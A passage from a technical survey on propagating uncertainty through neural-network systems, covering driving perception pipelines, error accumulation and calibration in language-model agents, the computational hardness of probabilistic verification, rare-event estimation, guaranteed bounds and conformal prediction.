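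The second test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, another chaotic system, with 200 points in space and a network of about 300,000 parameters. The method followed the mean and the early growth of the variance over 500 steps, about a quarter of the way to the system's limit of predictability. With 100 particles, the covariances between state and parameters alone took up 48 gigabytes. Leaving them out saved that memory but substantially understated the variance, as in the simple example.

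The run took about 13 hours, although processing the particles in parallel would shorten it. 3,000 ordinary runs of 500 steps need roughly 450 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in minutes. Ordinary sampling also keeps the correlation, as long as each run draws θ once and uses it throughout. It looks like the better choice for networks of this size. Both methods describe what the network would predict, so their agreement does not show that the network's forecasts match the real system.

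### When perception feeds prediction and planning

In a self-driving car, a perception model finds objects and lane edges in camera images, a prediction model uses its output to forecast how other road users will move, and a planner uses that forecast to choose the car's path. Suppose the perception model gives a shape at the kerb a 90 percent probability of being a litter bin and a 10 percent probability of being a crouching child, and that one child in five in that position steps into the road. If the prediction model receives both probabilities, it calculates a 2 percent chance that something enters the road, and a planner with a 1 percent threshold for slowing down will slow the car. If it receives only the best guess, "litter bin", it calculates a zero percent chance, and no later stage can recover the missing 10 percent.

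According to *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), McAllister and colleagues argued in 2017 that every stage should accept a distribution as input and pass a distribution on. In practice, designers approximate this in several ways. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes systems that pass explicit probabilities, systems that pass the perception network's internal features directly to the prediction network, and systems that bypass error-prone stages such as tracking.

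Several recent measurements concern maps. A car without a stored map has to infer the lane edges from its cameras, and its estimates may be uncertain where a truck hides the kerb. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) paired each of four mapping networks with each of two trajectory-prediction networks and gave the predictors a description of the map's uncertainty. Predictions improved in all eight combinations. In one of them, the miss rate (the share of cases where no predicted path ends near the true endpoint) fell by 23.6 percent.

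*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) passes uncertainty about a map line's position and, separately, its type to the trajectory predictor. It reports reductions in the miss rate of up to 22 percent. It also reports that a newer mapping network drew better maps than its predecessor but did not consistently lead to better predictions. A developer who evaluates each stage separately could therefore choose the wrong mapping network.

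For planning, *UncAD* (2025) compared its driving system with VAD, an existing one. Adding map uncertainty reduced the rate of conflicts between planned paths and the edge of the drivable area by 27 percent. A fuller version had 17 percent fewer collisions, but it also let the planner choose among several candidate paths, so not all of that gain comes from the uncertainty.

The probabilities also have to be roughly right. If the perception model had given the child a probability of 1 percent, the predicted chance of something entering the road would have been 0.2 percent, and the planner would not have slowed down. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) studies this in a simulator, where the car's own movements affect what happens next. It pairs one planner with two prediction models, only one of which accounts for uncertainty about object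 classes, and rescales the predicted covariances to see how the driving changes. According to its introduction, nobody had measured this sensitivity before.

Taking more images of the same object helps less than it seems to, because the same perception model is likely to misread the same shape in the same way. Ten images in a row can share one error, just as repeated readings from a speedometer can share a constant offset.

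### Errors that accumulate in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a command, and receives the result, until the task is finished. Everything the model has written so far is part of its next input. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research on language models' uncertainty still deals with single questions and answers.

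Suppose someone in Boston asks an agent to book a weekend in Portland, meaning Portland, Oregon, but the agent assumes Portland, Maine. It then books a bus, a hotel and a restaurant there, and each booking is sensible given the one before. At the third booking, the model could correctly assign a high probability to the restaurant being suitable for the trip it has planned. The doubtful decision was the earlier assumption about which Portland the person meant, and none of the later steps checks it.

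A simple way to score a whole run is to multiply the model's confidence at each step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that this can fail even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps both succeed when the same coin lands heads and fail when it lands tails. The calibrated confidence for each step is one half, so the product is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still one quarter, but the run never succeeds.

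They measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Each run had a limit of 50 steps, and a planning program checked whether each action moved the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a prediction that 49 percent of runs would reach that point without a wrong step, but 62 percent did. For all 50 steps, the prediction was 14 percent and the actual figure was 27 percent. More runs avoided wrong steps than predicted because wrong steps cluster in the same runs.

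So dependence between steps makes the product too low, while overconfidence at individual steps makes it too high. On chains of four maths problems, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had about ten times the effect of dependence, and the product greatly overstated the chance of success. Dependence may matter more in longer tasks, where it has more time to build up.

In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through, and the model's average stated confidence in that action was 86 percent. In six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet only one in ten completed the task, because undoing the error had used too many of the 50 steps.

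### What UProp calculates

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty of each decision into two parts. The intrinsic part is the entropy that remains when the earlier decisions are fixed. The extrinsic part is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, which measures how much of its uncertainty comes from them. If an agent picks one of the two Portlands at random, that decision has 1 bit of intrinsic uncertainty. If the agent then books a hotel in the city it picked, the hotel's city has no intrinsic uncertainty and 1 bit of extrinsic uncertainty.

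An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp runs the task ten times instead. At each step of a run, it samples ten possible decisions and follows one of them. It then estimates the extrinsic part from how much the sampled decisions at earlier steps differed in wording from the ones it followed. If all ten decisions at a step were the same, that step passes on no uncertainty.

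UProp adds up both parts over all the steps and treats the sum as the total uncertainty of the run, but the sum is larger than the true total. If the agent picks one of two cities at random and nine bookings follow from the choice, the entropy of the whole run is 1 bit, because the city determines every booking. UProp's exact sum, before an adjustment for length, would be 10 bits, since it counts the choice again at every step that depends on it. The sum may still be a good warning signal, because a mistake that affects nine later steps is serious.

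Duan and colleagues measured how well the score separates failures from successes using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp averaged 0.771 over five language models, compared with 0.748 for the best simple method, which averages the entropy of the individual steps. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593.

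Removing the extrinsic part from UProp lowered its score on the Linux tasks by about 5 points on average. UProp's gain of 2.3 points over simply averaging the entropies is the fairer measure of that part's benefit, because the reduced version did worse than the simple average.

UProp also has practical limits. It assumes that the same decisions always produce the same results, which leaves out unreliable tools and changing web pages. It requires running the task repeatedly, but an agent cannot pay an invoice ten times to see how its decisions vary. Like other scores based on repeated answers, it cannot detect a misreading that occurs in every run.

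### How well do the scores predict failure?

Later methods often learn from past runs whose outcomes are known. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, collect confidence signals from an entire run, summarise how the signals change and how stable they are, and fit a simple model that predicts success. They report that, on eight benchmarks, their method was better calibrated than strong alternatives and better at telling failures from successes.

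Tran-Truong and Le, whose 2026 work Lin and colleagues describe, treat the agent as moving at random between a few states until it succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent that is on track finishes the task with a probability of 20 percent at each step and goes off track with a probability of 10 percent. An agent that is off track recovers with a probability of 10 percent and fails for good with a probability of 20 percent. Otherwise the agent stays in its current state. Writing r for the chance of eventual success gives two equations:

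r_on = 0.2 + 0.7 r_on + 0.1 r_off

r_off = 0.1 r_on + 0.7 r_off

The solution is 75 percent for an agent on track and 25 percent for one off track. It accounts for possible recovery, which a product of step confidences leaves out. However, it assumes that only the current state matters, so it treats an agent that goes off track at step 45 of 50 the same as one that goes off track at step 5.

An agent can also state its chance of success at each step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this. The reward included the term 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Like the squared loss for the coin, this term rewards stating the true probability. The table compares stated confidence with baselines that don't take into account what the agent is doing. The baseline of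 Lin and colleagues uses only the number of steps so far, and Hathidara's also uses the length of the model's output.

| Source | Task and model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Lin and colleagues | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.293 | 0.768 |
| Hathidara | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.681 | 0.787 |
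| Hathidara | TextWorld (text games), Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| Hathidara | WebShop (online shopping), Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The step count predicts failure well because failing runs tend to continue until they reach the limit, so an agent still working at step 45 has probably failed. Llama's figure is below 0.5, which means it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Training added information beyond the baseline. After removing the effects of step number and output length, Hathidara found AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 on the three tasks, while the untrained model was close to chance. Most of the improvement came from recognising at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder.

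Stated confidence is least reliable late in a run. In the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, understated its chance of success by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps and overstated it by 42 points over the last ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, also became more overconfident on questions that took up to six steps. It overstated its chance of success by 25 points in the early steps and 61 points in the late ones, although the late figure comes from only 13 observations.

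### What can an agent still find out?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit a system that can ask questions. For example, uncertainty about which Portland a person means seems aleatoric, because more training data would not resolve it. It becomes epistemic if the agent can ask, and aleatoric again when the agent decides to stop asking. The label therefore depends on the modeller's plans, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue, even within a single conversation.

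They propose studying missing information directly. A user may leave out a fact, such as the state, or not make the task clear. The agent then has to decide which questions are worth asking, since the user may not know the answer and will lose patience with too many. They also want agents to explain in words which possibilities remain and what information would decide between them. They accept that the two traditional terms are still useful for training, especially for choosing which data to collect, and that numbers work better than explanations when another program must act on the result.

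Relabelling the uncertainty still does not change the total, but the agent also needs to estimate how much of it each available action would remove. Asking the user would settle which Portland she means, and a search would settle whether the hotel has a free room, but neither would settle whether the flight will be late.

Timing also matters. An agent that asks about the city before the first booking only has to send one message, but if it asks after the last one, the answer may come too late for a refund. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about two agents with the same chance of failure. One has opened the wrong file and can close it, while the other has emailed the wrong person. A single failure score would be the same for both, although stepping in now helps only the first.

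## How nearly can the output distribution be computed?

Once an engineer has chosen the distribution of true speeds and the posterior for θ, the chance that the car needs more than 25 metres is fixed. With independent errors and no outcome noise, it is 8.8 percent. A program can compute such a probability exactly, estimate it from random draws, or find bounds guaranteed to contain it.

For the car, ordinary numerical integration gives the 8.8 percent to many decimal places, and random sampling comes close with 1,000 draws. To get guaranteed limits on the probability, the engineer can divide the range of speeds into strips 1 m/s wide. At 11 m/s, the car needs more than 25 metres if θ exceeds 2.27, which has a probability of 18 percent. At 12 m/s, θ only has to exceed 2.08, which has a probability of 39 percent, so the probability at any speed in that strip is between 18 and 39 percent. Weighting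 each strip's limits by the probability of that strip and adding them up gives limits of 5.2 and 14.6 percent on the overall probability. Strips 0.1 m/s wide give limits of 8.3 and 9.3 percent.

The calculation takes little computation because only two numbers are uncertain and the distance always rises with speed. Eighty narrow strips cover the speeds from 6 to 14 m/s. A grid with 80 divisions for each of five uncertain inputs would have 80⁵, or about 3.3 billion, boxes, and a neural network's output may rise and fall several times within a single box.

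### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a small network that makes the difficulty of exact computation easy to see. It turns a logical formula into a ReLU network whose output is the number of clauses that are true. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", and the whole formula is true if every clause is true. For example:

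(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c)

Each variable becomes an input z, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Two ReLU units represent each condition:

a: 2 ReLU(z − ½) − 2 ReLU(z − 1)

not a: 2 ReLU(½ − z) − 2 ReLU(−z)

If z is 1, the upper line gives 1 and the lower line gives 0. If z is 0, the values swap. For each clause, the network adds the values of the three conditions to get a sum s, and two more units cap s at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The last unit adds the capped sums. For this formula, the network has 17 units besides its three inputs.

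Three fair coin tosses now set a, b and c. If b or c is true, both clauses are true and the output is 2. If b and c are both false, one clause is false whatever a is, and the output is 1. Six of the eight equally likely cases give 2, so the output is 2 with probability 6/8. Multiplying that probability by 8 gives 6, the number of assignments that make the formula true.

For any formula with n variables and m clauses, the number of satisfying assignments is likewise 2ⁿ times the probability that the output reaches m. A program that quickly computed exact output probabilities for all ReLU networks could therefore count satisfying assignments quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Listing all the cases works for three variables, but with 60 variables there are more than 10¹⁸ cases to list.

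Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs, which are the inputs that make it break a stated safety rule, is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions when each solution is easy to check, and a fast method for a #P-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Their proof also converts formulas into ReLU networks, so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. Deciding whether a network has any unsafe input is already NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Counting unsafe inputs is at least as hard, because the count shows whether there are any.

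### Counting unsafe inputs

Marzari and colleagues also built an exact counter. It relies on a verifier, a program that either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists. The counter uses the verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the counter cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It then adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces. In their worked example, a tiny network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, has 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7 percent.

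On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact counter took three to four hours. With five inputs and hidden layers of the same kind, it had not finished after 24 hours.

Their approximate counter follows one random path through the splits. At each split, it samples some unsafe inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the region is small enough for an exact count, which it multiplies by 2^s. Each unsafe input has a 1/2^s chance of being in the final region, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts divide the unsafe inputs unevenly.

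To turn the estimate into a lower limit, the program divides it by 2^β, where β is a small margin. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with a probability of at most 1/2^β. The limit from one run is therefore too high with at most that probability, and the smallest limit from t independent runs is too high with a probability of at most 1/2^(βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and 350 runs, which makes this bound 1/2⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. They state a confidence of at least 99 percent for the interval, but since either limit can fail, the argument supports only 98.4 percent.

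The main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system recommends the advice with the lowest score. One rule says that if another aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score, which would rank it last. Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the networks break this rule. The exact counter did not finish within 24 hours on any of them. The approximate counter took about four hours per network and gave intervals for the violation rate that were 2.8 percentage points wide on average. For one network, the interval was 2.35 to 5.22 percent.

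Plain random sampling would have done better. About 26,500 uniformly random inputs are enough for an interval 2 percentage points wide with 99 percent confidence, and a network this small can process them in about a second. The difference is even larger for another rule, which all 45 networks obey. The approximate counter's upper limits on the violation rate were between 2.3 and 2.9 percent for the five networks reported, whereas 26,500 random inputs with no violations would give an upper limit below 0.02 percent.

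A violation rate equals the probability of a violation only if all inputs in the region are equally likely. Real encounters between aircraft are not spread evenly over distances, speeds and angles, so a network that violates the rule on 3 percent of the region may violate it far more or less often in flight.

### When the parameters are uncertain too

In these counting problems, the parameters are fixed and only the input varies. Wurm also lets each parameter lie anywhere in a small range, as it might after a memory fault or on analog hardware, and asks whether some choice of parameters and input leads to a forbidden output.

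A network of identity nodes only adds up weighted inputs. If its parameters are fixed, it computes a linear function, and the question can be answered quickly by linear programming. Wurm proves that with uncertain parameters, even for these simple networks, the question is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains all of NP and may be larger.

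The cause is the same multiplication that produced the interaction term uv in the car example. A parameter multiplies the value that reaches it, so two uncertain parameters in a row give a product of two unknowns. Suppose the input is fixed at 1, and parameters p and q send the values p and q to two nodes. Another edge, also with parameter q, multiplies the value p to give pq. If the forbidden output requires pq = 1 and p + p = q, the network can produce it only if p is 1/√2 and q is √2. A network can express any problem in the class by combining many such products and sums.

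The result still holds when the parameters' ranges are narrow. In a network with 1,000 parameters, each could vary by only a millionth, or by one over any other fixed power of the number of parameters. The proof needs some parameters to appear on two edges, as q does here. Such sharing is normal in image networks, which apply the same weights at every position. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard without sharing, or when only one parameter is uncertain. Like the counting result, this one concerns the worst case over all networks.

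It also concerns only whether a violation exists, not how probable it is. In the example, exactly one pair of values for p and q produces the forbidden output, and that pair has probability zero if p and q have smooth distributions.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard networks do not depend on such perfect coincidences, because adding a little random noise to their parameters does not make them easy. The proof uses another clause-counting network, whose highest possible output is a third of the number of clauses that can be true at once. It considers formulas that either can be made completely true or always leave at least a tenth of their clauses false, since telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. With m clauses, the highest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30.

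Soltanalian then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every parameter. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than the gap allows, and it changes the verifier's correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03 percent for 64 clauses. An exact verifier that was fast on average over this noise would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The noise is drawn once and the verifier then examines a fixed network, so the result does not cover averaging predictions over a posterior.

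### What the hardness results leave open

Many papers once made the stronger claim that problems like these need exponential time. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a formula with three conditions per clause can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation in October 2026, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so running-time claims that rest on the hypothesis have lost their support. The completeness results of Marzari and colleagues and of Wurm do not use the hypothesis, and Soltanalian assumes only that NP has no fast randomised method. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, and so whether fast exact methods exist for NP-complete problems.

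Even if no fast general method exists, a particular network may be easy to analyze. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, but training does not usually produce a network that encodes a difficult formula. Marzari and colleagues ran a modern verifier on five of the ACAS Xu networks. It found a violation in three of them, taking about 8 seconds each, and proved that the other two had none, taking under a minute and a half each. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) likewise point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the #P-hardness of probabilistic verification does not settle which cases a program can solve in practice.

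The results also concern exact answers, and an approximate probability can be cheap. Suppose a program draws n independent cases and reports the share in which the car needs more than 25 metres. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share differs from the true probability by ε or more:

2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5 percent with ε = 0.01 gives n of about 18,400. The formula does not contain the number of inputs, parameters or layers, so the same number of draws is enough for the car's two unknowns and for a network with a billion parameters, although each draw takes much longer for the large network. For the clause-counting network with 60 variables, this many draws would estimate the share of satisfying assignments to within one percentage point, even though the exact count may be infeasible to compute.

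The draws have to come from the right distribution. Draws from an approximate posterior, such as dropout or a small ensemble, give an accurate estimate of the approximation's predictions, which may differ from those of the exact posterior. Splitting the total uncertainty between its sources takes more runs than estimating the total, because more runs are needed to reduce the bias in nested sampling.

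An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for an event with a probability of one in a billion. Such an event almost never appears in 18,400 draws, so the estimate is zero, which is within 0.01 of the truth but can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. For a small probability p, the estimate from n draws has a standard error of about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) relative to p. Reducing this relative error to 10 percent takes n = 100/p draws, or 10¹¹ for a one-in-a-billion event. A program that runs a small network a million times per second needs about 28 hours for that many draws. At ten runs per second, it would need more than 300 years. These are simulated cases, and tests on a road would take much longer.

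### Estimating rare outputs

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing cases from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the change. The chance that the car needs more than 40 metres is about 1.3 in a million, so plain sampling would need about 78 million draws for a relative error of 10 percent. The most likely way to exceed 40 metres is a speed of about 12.9 m/s together with a slope of about 3.1. If the program centres its draws there, with the same standard deviations as before, a large share of them exceed 40 metres. The program weights each of these by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. About 550 draws then give the same 10 percent error.

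*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* applies this idea to the chance that a model produces a particular token.

The 2024 paper covers two versions of importance sampling. Both start from the ordinary distribution of inputs and give more weight to inputs that bring the model closer to the rare output. One version chooses each input token independently. The other lets the tokens depend on each other, which represents likely inputs better but requires a slower sampling procedure called Metropolis–Hastings. The paper tests its methods only on outputs too rare to expect even once in the allowed number of samples. Plain sampling would usually return zero for these outputs, so the paper compares its methods with the best constant guess.

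Importance sampling depends on finding all the inputs that cause the rare output. If the new distribution almost never produces a second, unrelated group of these inputs, the estimate is too low, and the draws don't reveal the error.

The paper's other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to values inside the model on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare event. This needs no search for failing inputs, but far from the data, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. A bell curve with the car's correct mean and variance gives nearly the right probability of exceeding 25 metres, but its probability of exceeding 40 metres, 1.6 in 100 million, is about 80 times too low.

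### Limits that are certain

Sampling always leaves some chance that the estimate is far off. Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed limits for a network with fixed parameters and a known input distribution. Their method divides the inputs into boxes and works out which outputs the network can produce from the inputs in each box.

The simplest way to do that is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. These limits always hold but are often too wide. In the clause-counting network, the values for "a" and "not a" each range from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives their sum an upper limit of 2, although at most one is above zero for any z. Splitting the box at z = ½ solves the problem, because one of the two values is always zero in each half. Branch and bound repeats this, splitting every box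 whose limits are too wide to show whether it is safe.

The total probability of the boxes shown to be unsafe is a lower bound on the failure probability. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. On an ACAS Xu test of how likely noise is to change the system's advice, Boetius and colleagues' method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program that also gives guaranteed results.

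Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts more carefully, using sampled inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. Their program works next on the undecided box with the highest probability, and stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen limit. They report that it is up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

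Normal distributions extend to infinity, so the program starts from one large box that contains almost all of the probability, for example more than 99.999 percent. Anything outside that box stays undecided. If a thousandth of a percent lies outside, the upper limit on the failure probability cannot fall below one in 100,000, however finely the program divides the box. Showing that the failure probability is at most one in a billion requires a larger starting box.

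### Adding up the linear regions

A ReLU network's input range can also be split exactly where the network's formula changes. Suppose a network predicts stopping distance in metres as 2x + 2 ReLU(x − 10), where x is the speed in m/s. Up to 10 m/s, the distance is 2x, which never exceeds 20 metres. Above 10 m/s, it is 4x − 20, which exceeds 25 metres if the speed is above 11.25 m/s. If the true speed is normally distributed with a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the predicted distance has a 10.6 percent chance of exceeding 25 metres. This result is exact for the network because the calculation covers every region and each region has a simple formula.

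*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to several inputs. The regions become many-sided shapes, and the method adds up the probability in the part of each shape where the output is below a given value. If the input density is a polynomial on each piece of a bounded range, the method computes every term exactly. It encloses any other density between two simpler ones, and a network with smooth activation functions between two ReLU networks. Both steps give lower and upper bounds on the probability, and these bounds converge as the pieces get smaller.

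The amount of computation grows with the number of regions. With L layers of at most w units and k inputs, that number can grow as w^(kL). For three layers of 12 units, this expression is about 3 million for two inputs and 9 trillion for four. The actual number of regions may be far smaller, but the tests used only small networks with one to three uncertain inputs.

In a test that predicted the progress of diabetes, the upper and lower limits on the cumulative probability were 0.013 apart on average. Kofnov and colleagues note that estimates from 100 million random draws fell outside these limits at about 7 of 20 points. Those estimates were almost certainly wrong by only a tiny amount, because their standard error is at most 0.00005. Sampling was much more precise overall, but only the limits are guaranteed to contain the true probability.

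Some analytic formulas are only approximate. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) carries a transformed version of the input distribution through a ReLU network and describes the method as free of any loss of accuracy. Its formula for the output multiplies together one term for each unit in the last layer, which is correct only if those units are independent. Units that share an input generally are not. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its variance is 1 if x is standard normal, but treating the two units as independent gives a variance of 0.68.

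### Limits for Bayesian networks

All these limits treat θ as known. Kofnov and colleagues justify this by calling epistemic uncertainty secondary in neural networks, which is hard to accept when a network has little training data. Boetius and colleagues give a practical reason. A network usually has far more parameters than inputs, so a Bayesian neural network requires boxes in a space with many more dimensions.

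Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters with independent normal posteriors. A box that extends three standard deviations to either side of every mean contains only 6.7 percent of the posterior, because at least one parameter usually lies outside its range. Extending the box to 4.75 standard deviations captures 99.8 percent, but the resulting limits are very wide. For example, if one unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Interval arithmetic allows for every weight being at the same end of its range, so it lets the sum vary by 47.5 in either direction. Splitting the box into smaller ones would tighten the limits, but halving every parameter's range just once would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

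Another approach replaces a network that has random parameters with a simpler distribution and bounds the resulting error. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions and gives a guaranteed error bound.

### When the input distribution is itself uncertain

The engineer may not know the exact distribution of true speeds either. Figueiredo and colleagues start from a best guess and allow every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance r of it. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, which they measure in their experiments as the root mean square of the distance moved. If r is 0.1 m/s, they allow any distribution that the engineer can reach by changing the speeds in her best guess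 by a root mean square of at most 0.1 m/s.

The program replaces the best guess with a limited number of points, each with its own probability, and runs the function on each point. This replacement adds an error d, which the program can compute. For a straight-line rule with one input, the true output distribution is then within

slope × (r + d)

of the computed one. With more points, d shrinks towards zero but r remains. For the rule y = 2x with r = 0.1 m/s, the limit cannot fall below 0.2 metres, however many points the program uses. Their experiments show the same pattern. The limits approached zero when r was zero, and levelled off above zero when r was 0.1.

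For curved functions, the simplest limit on the error uses the function's steepest slope anywhere, and it can be far too high when each prediction becomes the next input. In Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, this limit reached 1.1 × 10¹⁴ after 50 steps. A refined limit, which accounts for the car's position and speed staying within a fixed range, was 3.2. The actual error, estimated from random samples, was about 0.07, so even the refined limit was almost 50 times too high.

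Small changes in a distribution can also greatly change the probability of rare events. With θ fixed at 2 and a speed of 10 ± 1 m/s, the car has a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding 12.5 m/s and hitting the obstacle. If every speed between about 11.7 and 12.5 m/s is raised to just over 12.5 m/s and the others stay the same, the new distribution is still within 0.1 m/s of the old one, but the probability of a collision rises to about 4 percent.

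## Can a stated uncertainty be checked against outcomes?

When speed and slope are both uncertain, the car has an 8.8 percent chance of needing more than 25 metres to stop. One stop cannot test that figure, because a single outcome can disprove a stated probability only if that probability was 0 or 100 percent.

The engineer can test the figure only on a group of cases. If 1,000 cars each have an 8.8 percent chance, about 88 should need more than 25 metres, with a standard deviation of 9. A count of 180 would show that the figure is wrong, but a count of 95 would fit a true chance of 10 percent about as well as 8.8 percent. Testers rarely have many cases with exactly the same stated probability, so they often use intervals instead. If the system gives a 90 percent interval for every case, about 90 percent of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals, whatever the speeds were.

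The errors also have to vary between cases. A thousand stops by one car with one learned slope involve a thousand speedometer errors but only one error in θ, so they test the model uncertainty only once.

Coverage at a single level is a weak test, since intervals can be calibrated at 90 percent but not at 50 percent. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) therefore averaged the gap between stated and observed coverage over many levels. Their models predicted the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism. The researchers also measured the width of the stated distributions, because intervals can be calibrated but too wide to be useful.

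The third test discarded the most uncertain predictions first and measured the error of the rest. An ensemble of random forests (averages of many decision trees) did best, although its intervals were far too narrow, with an average coverage gap of 25 percentage points. This is possible because the test depends only on how the predictions rank by uncertainty. Halving every stated standard deviation would ruin the calibration but leave that ranking unchanged.

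### Good coverage overall, poor coverage in fog

Suppose a system's 90 percent intervals contain the true stopping distance on 92.1 percent of trips in clear weather, but on only 50 percent of trips in fog. Clear weather accounts for 95 percent of trips and fog for 5 percent. Overall coverage is then

0.95 × 92.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 90.0%

Of 10,000 trips, 9,500 are in clear weather, with about 750 misses, and 500 are in fog, with 250 misses. The total of 1,000 misses matches the system's stated coverage of 90 percent, but a quarter of them happen in fog. If fog covers 30 percent of trips the next month, overall coverage falls to 79 percent, even though coverage in each kind of weather is unchanged.

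*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's intervals could have 95 percent coverage overall but miss the true value for every patient under 25, as long as coverage above 95 percent among older patients made up for it.

A small test may not reveal the problem. A hundred trips include about five in fog, and even if coverage in fog were 90 percent, there would be an 8 percent chance of two or more misses among those five. A thousand trips include about 50 in fog, with about 25 misses instead of the expected 5, which is clear evidence. But this comparison requires a record of which trips were foggy.

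### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed overall coverage. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the engineer sets aside some test stops, say 99, and trains the model on the others. She runs the trained model on the 99 calibration stops, records the absolute error for each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90 percent coverage with n calibration stops, she picks the error with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, which here is the 90th. If that error is 3 metres, the interval for every future stop is the prediction plus or minus 3 metres.

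The guarantee holds if the 99 calibration stops and the new stop are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 stops is equally probable. The new stop's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the outcome falls inside the interval.

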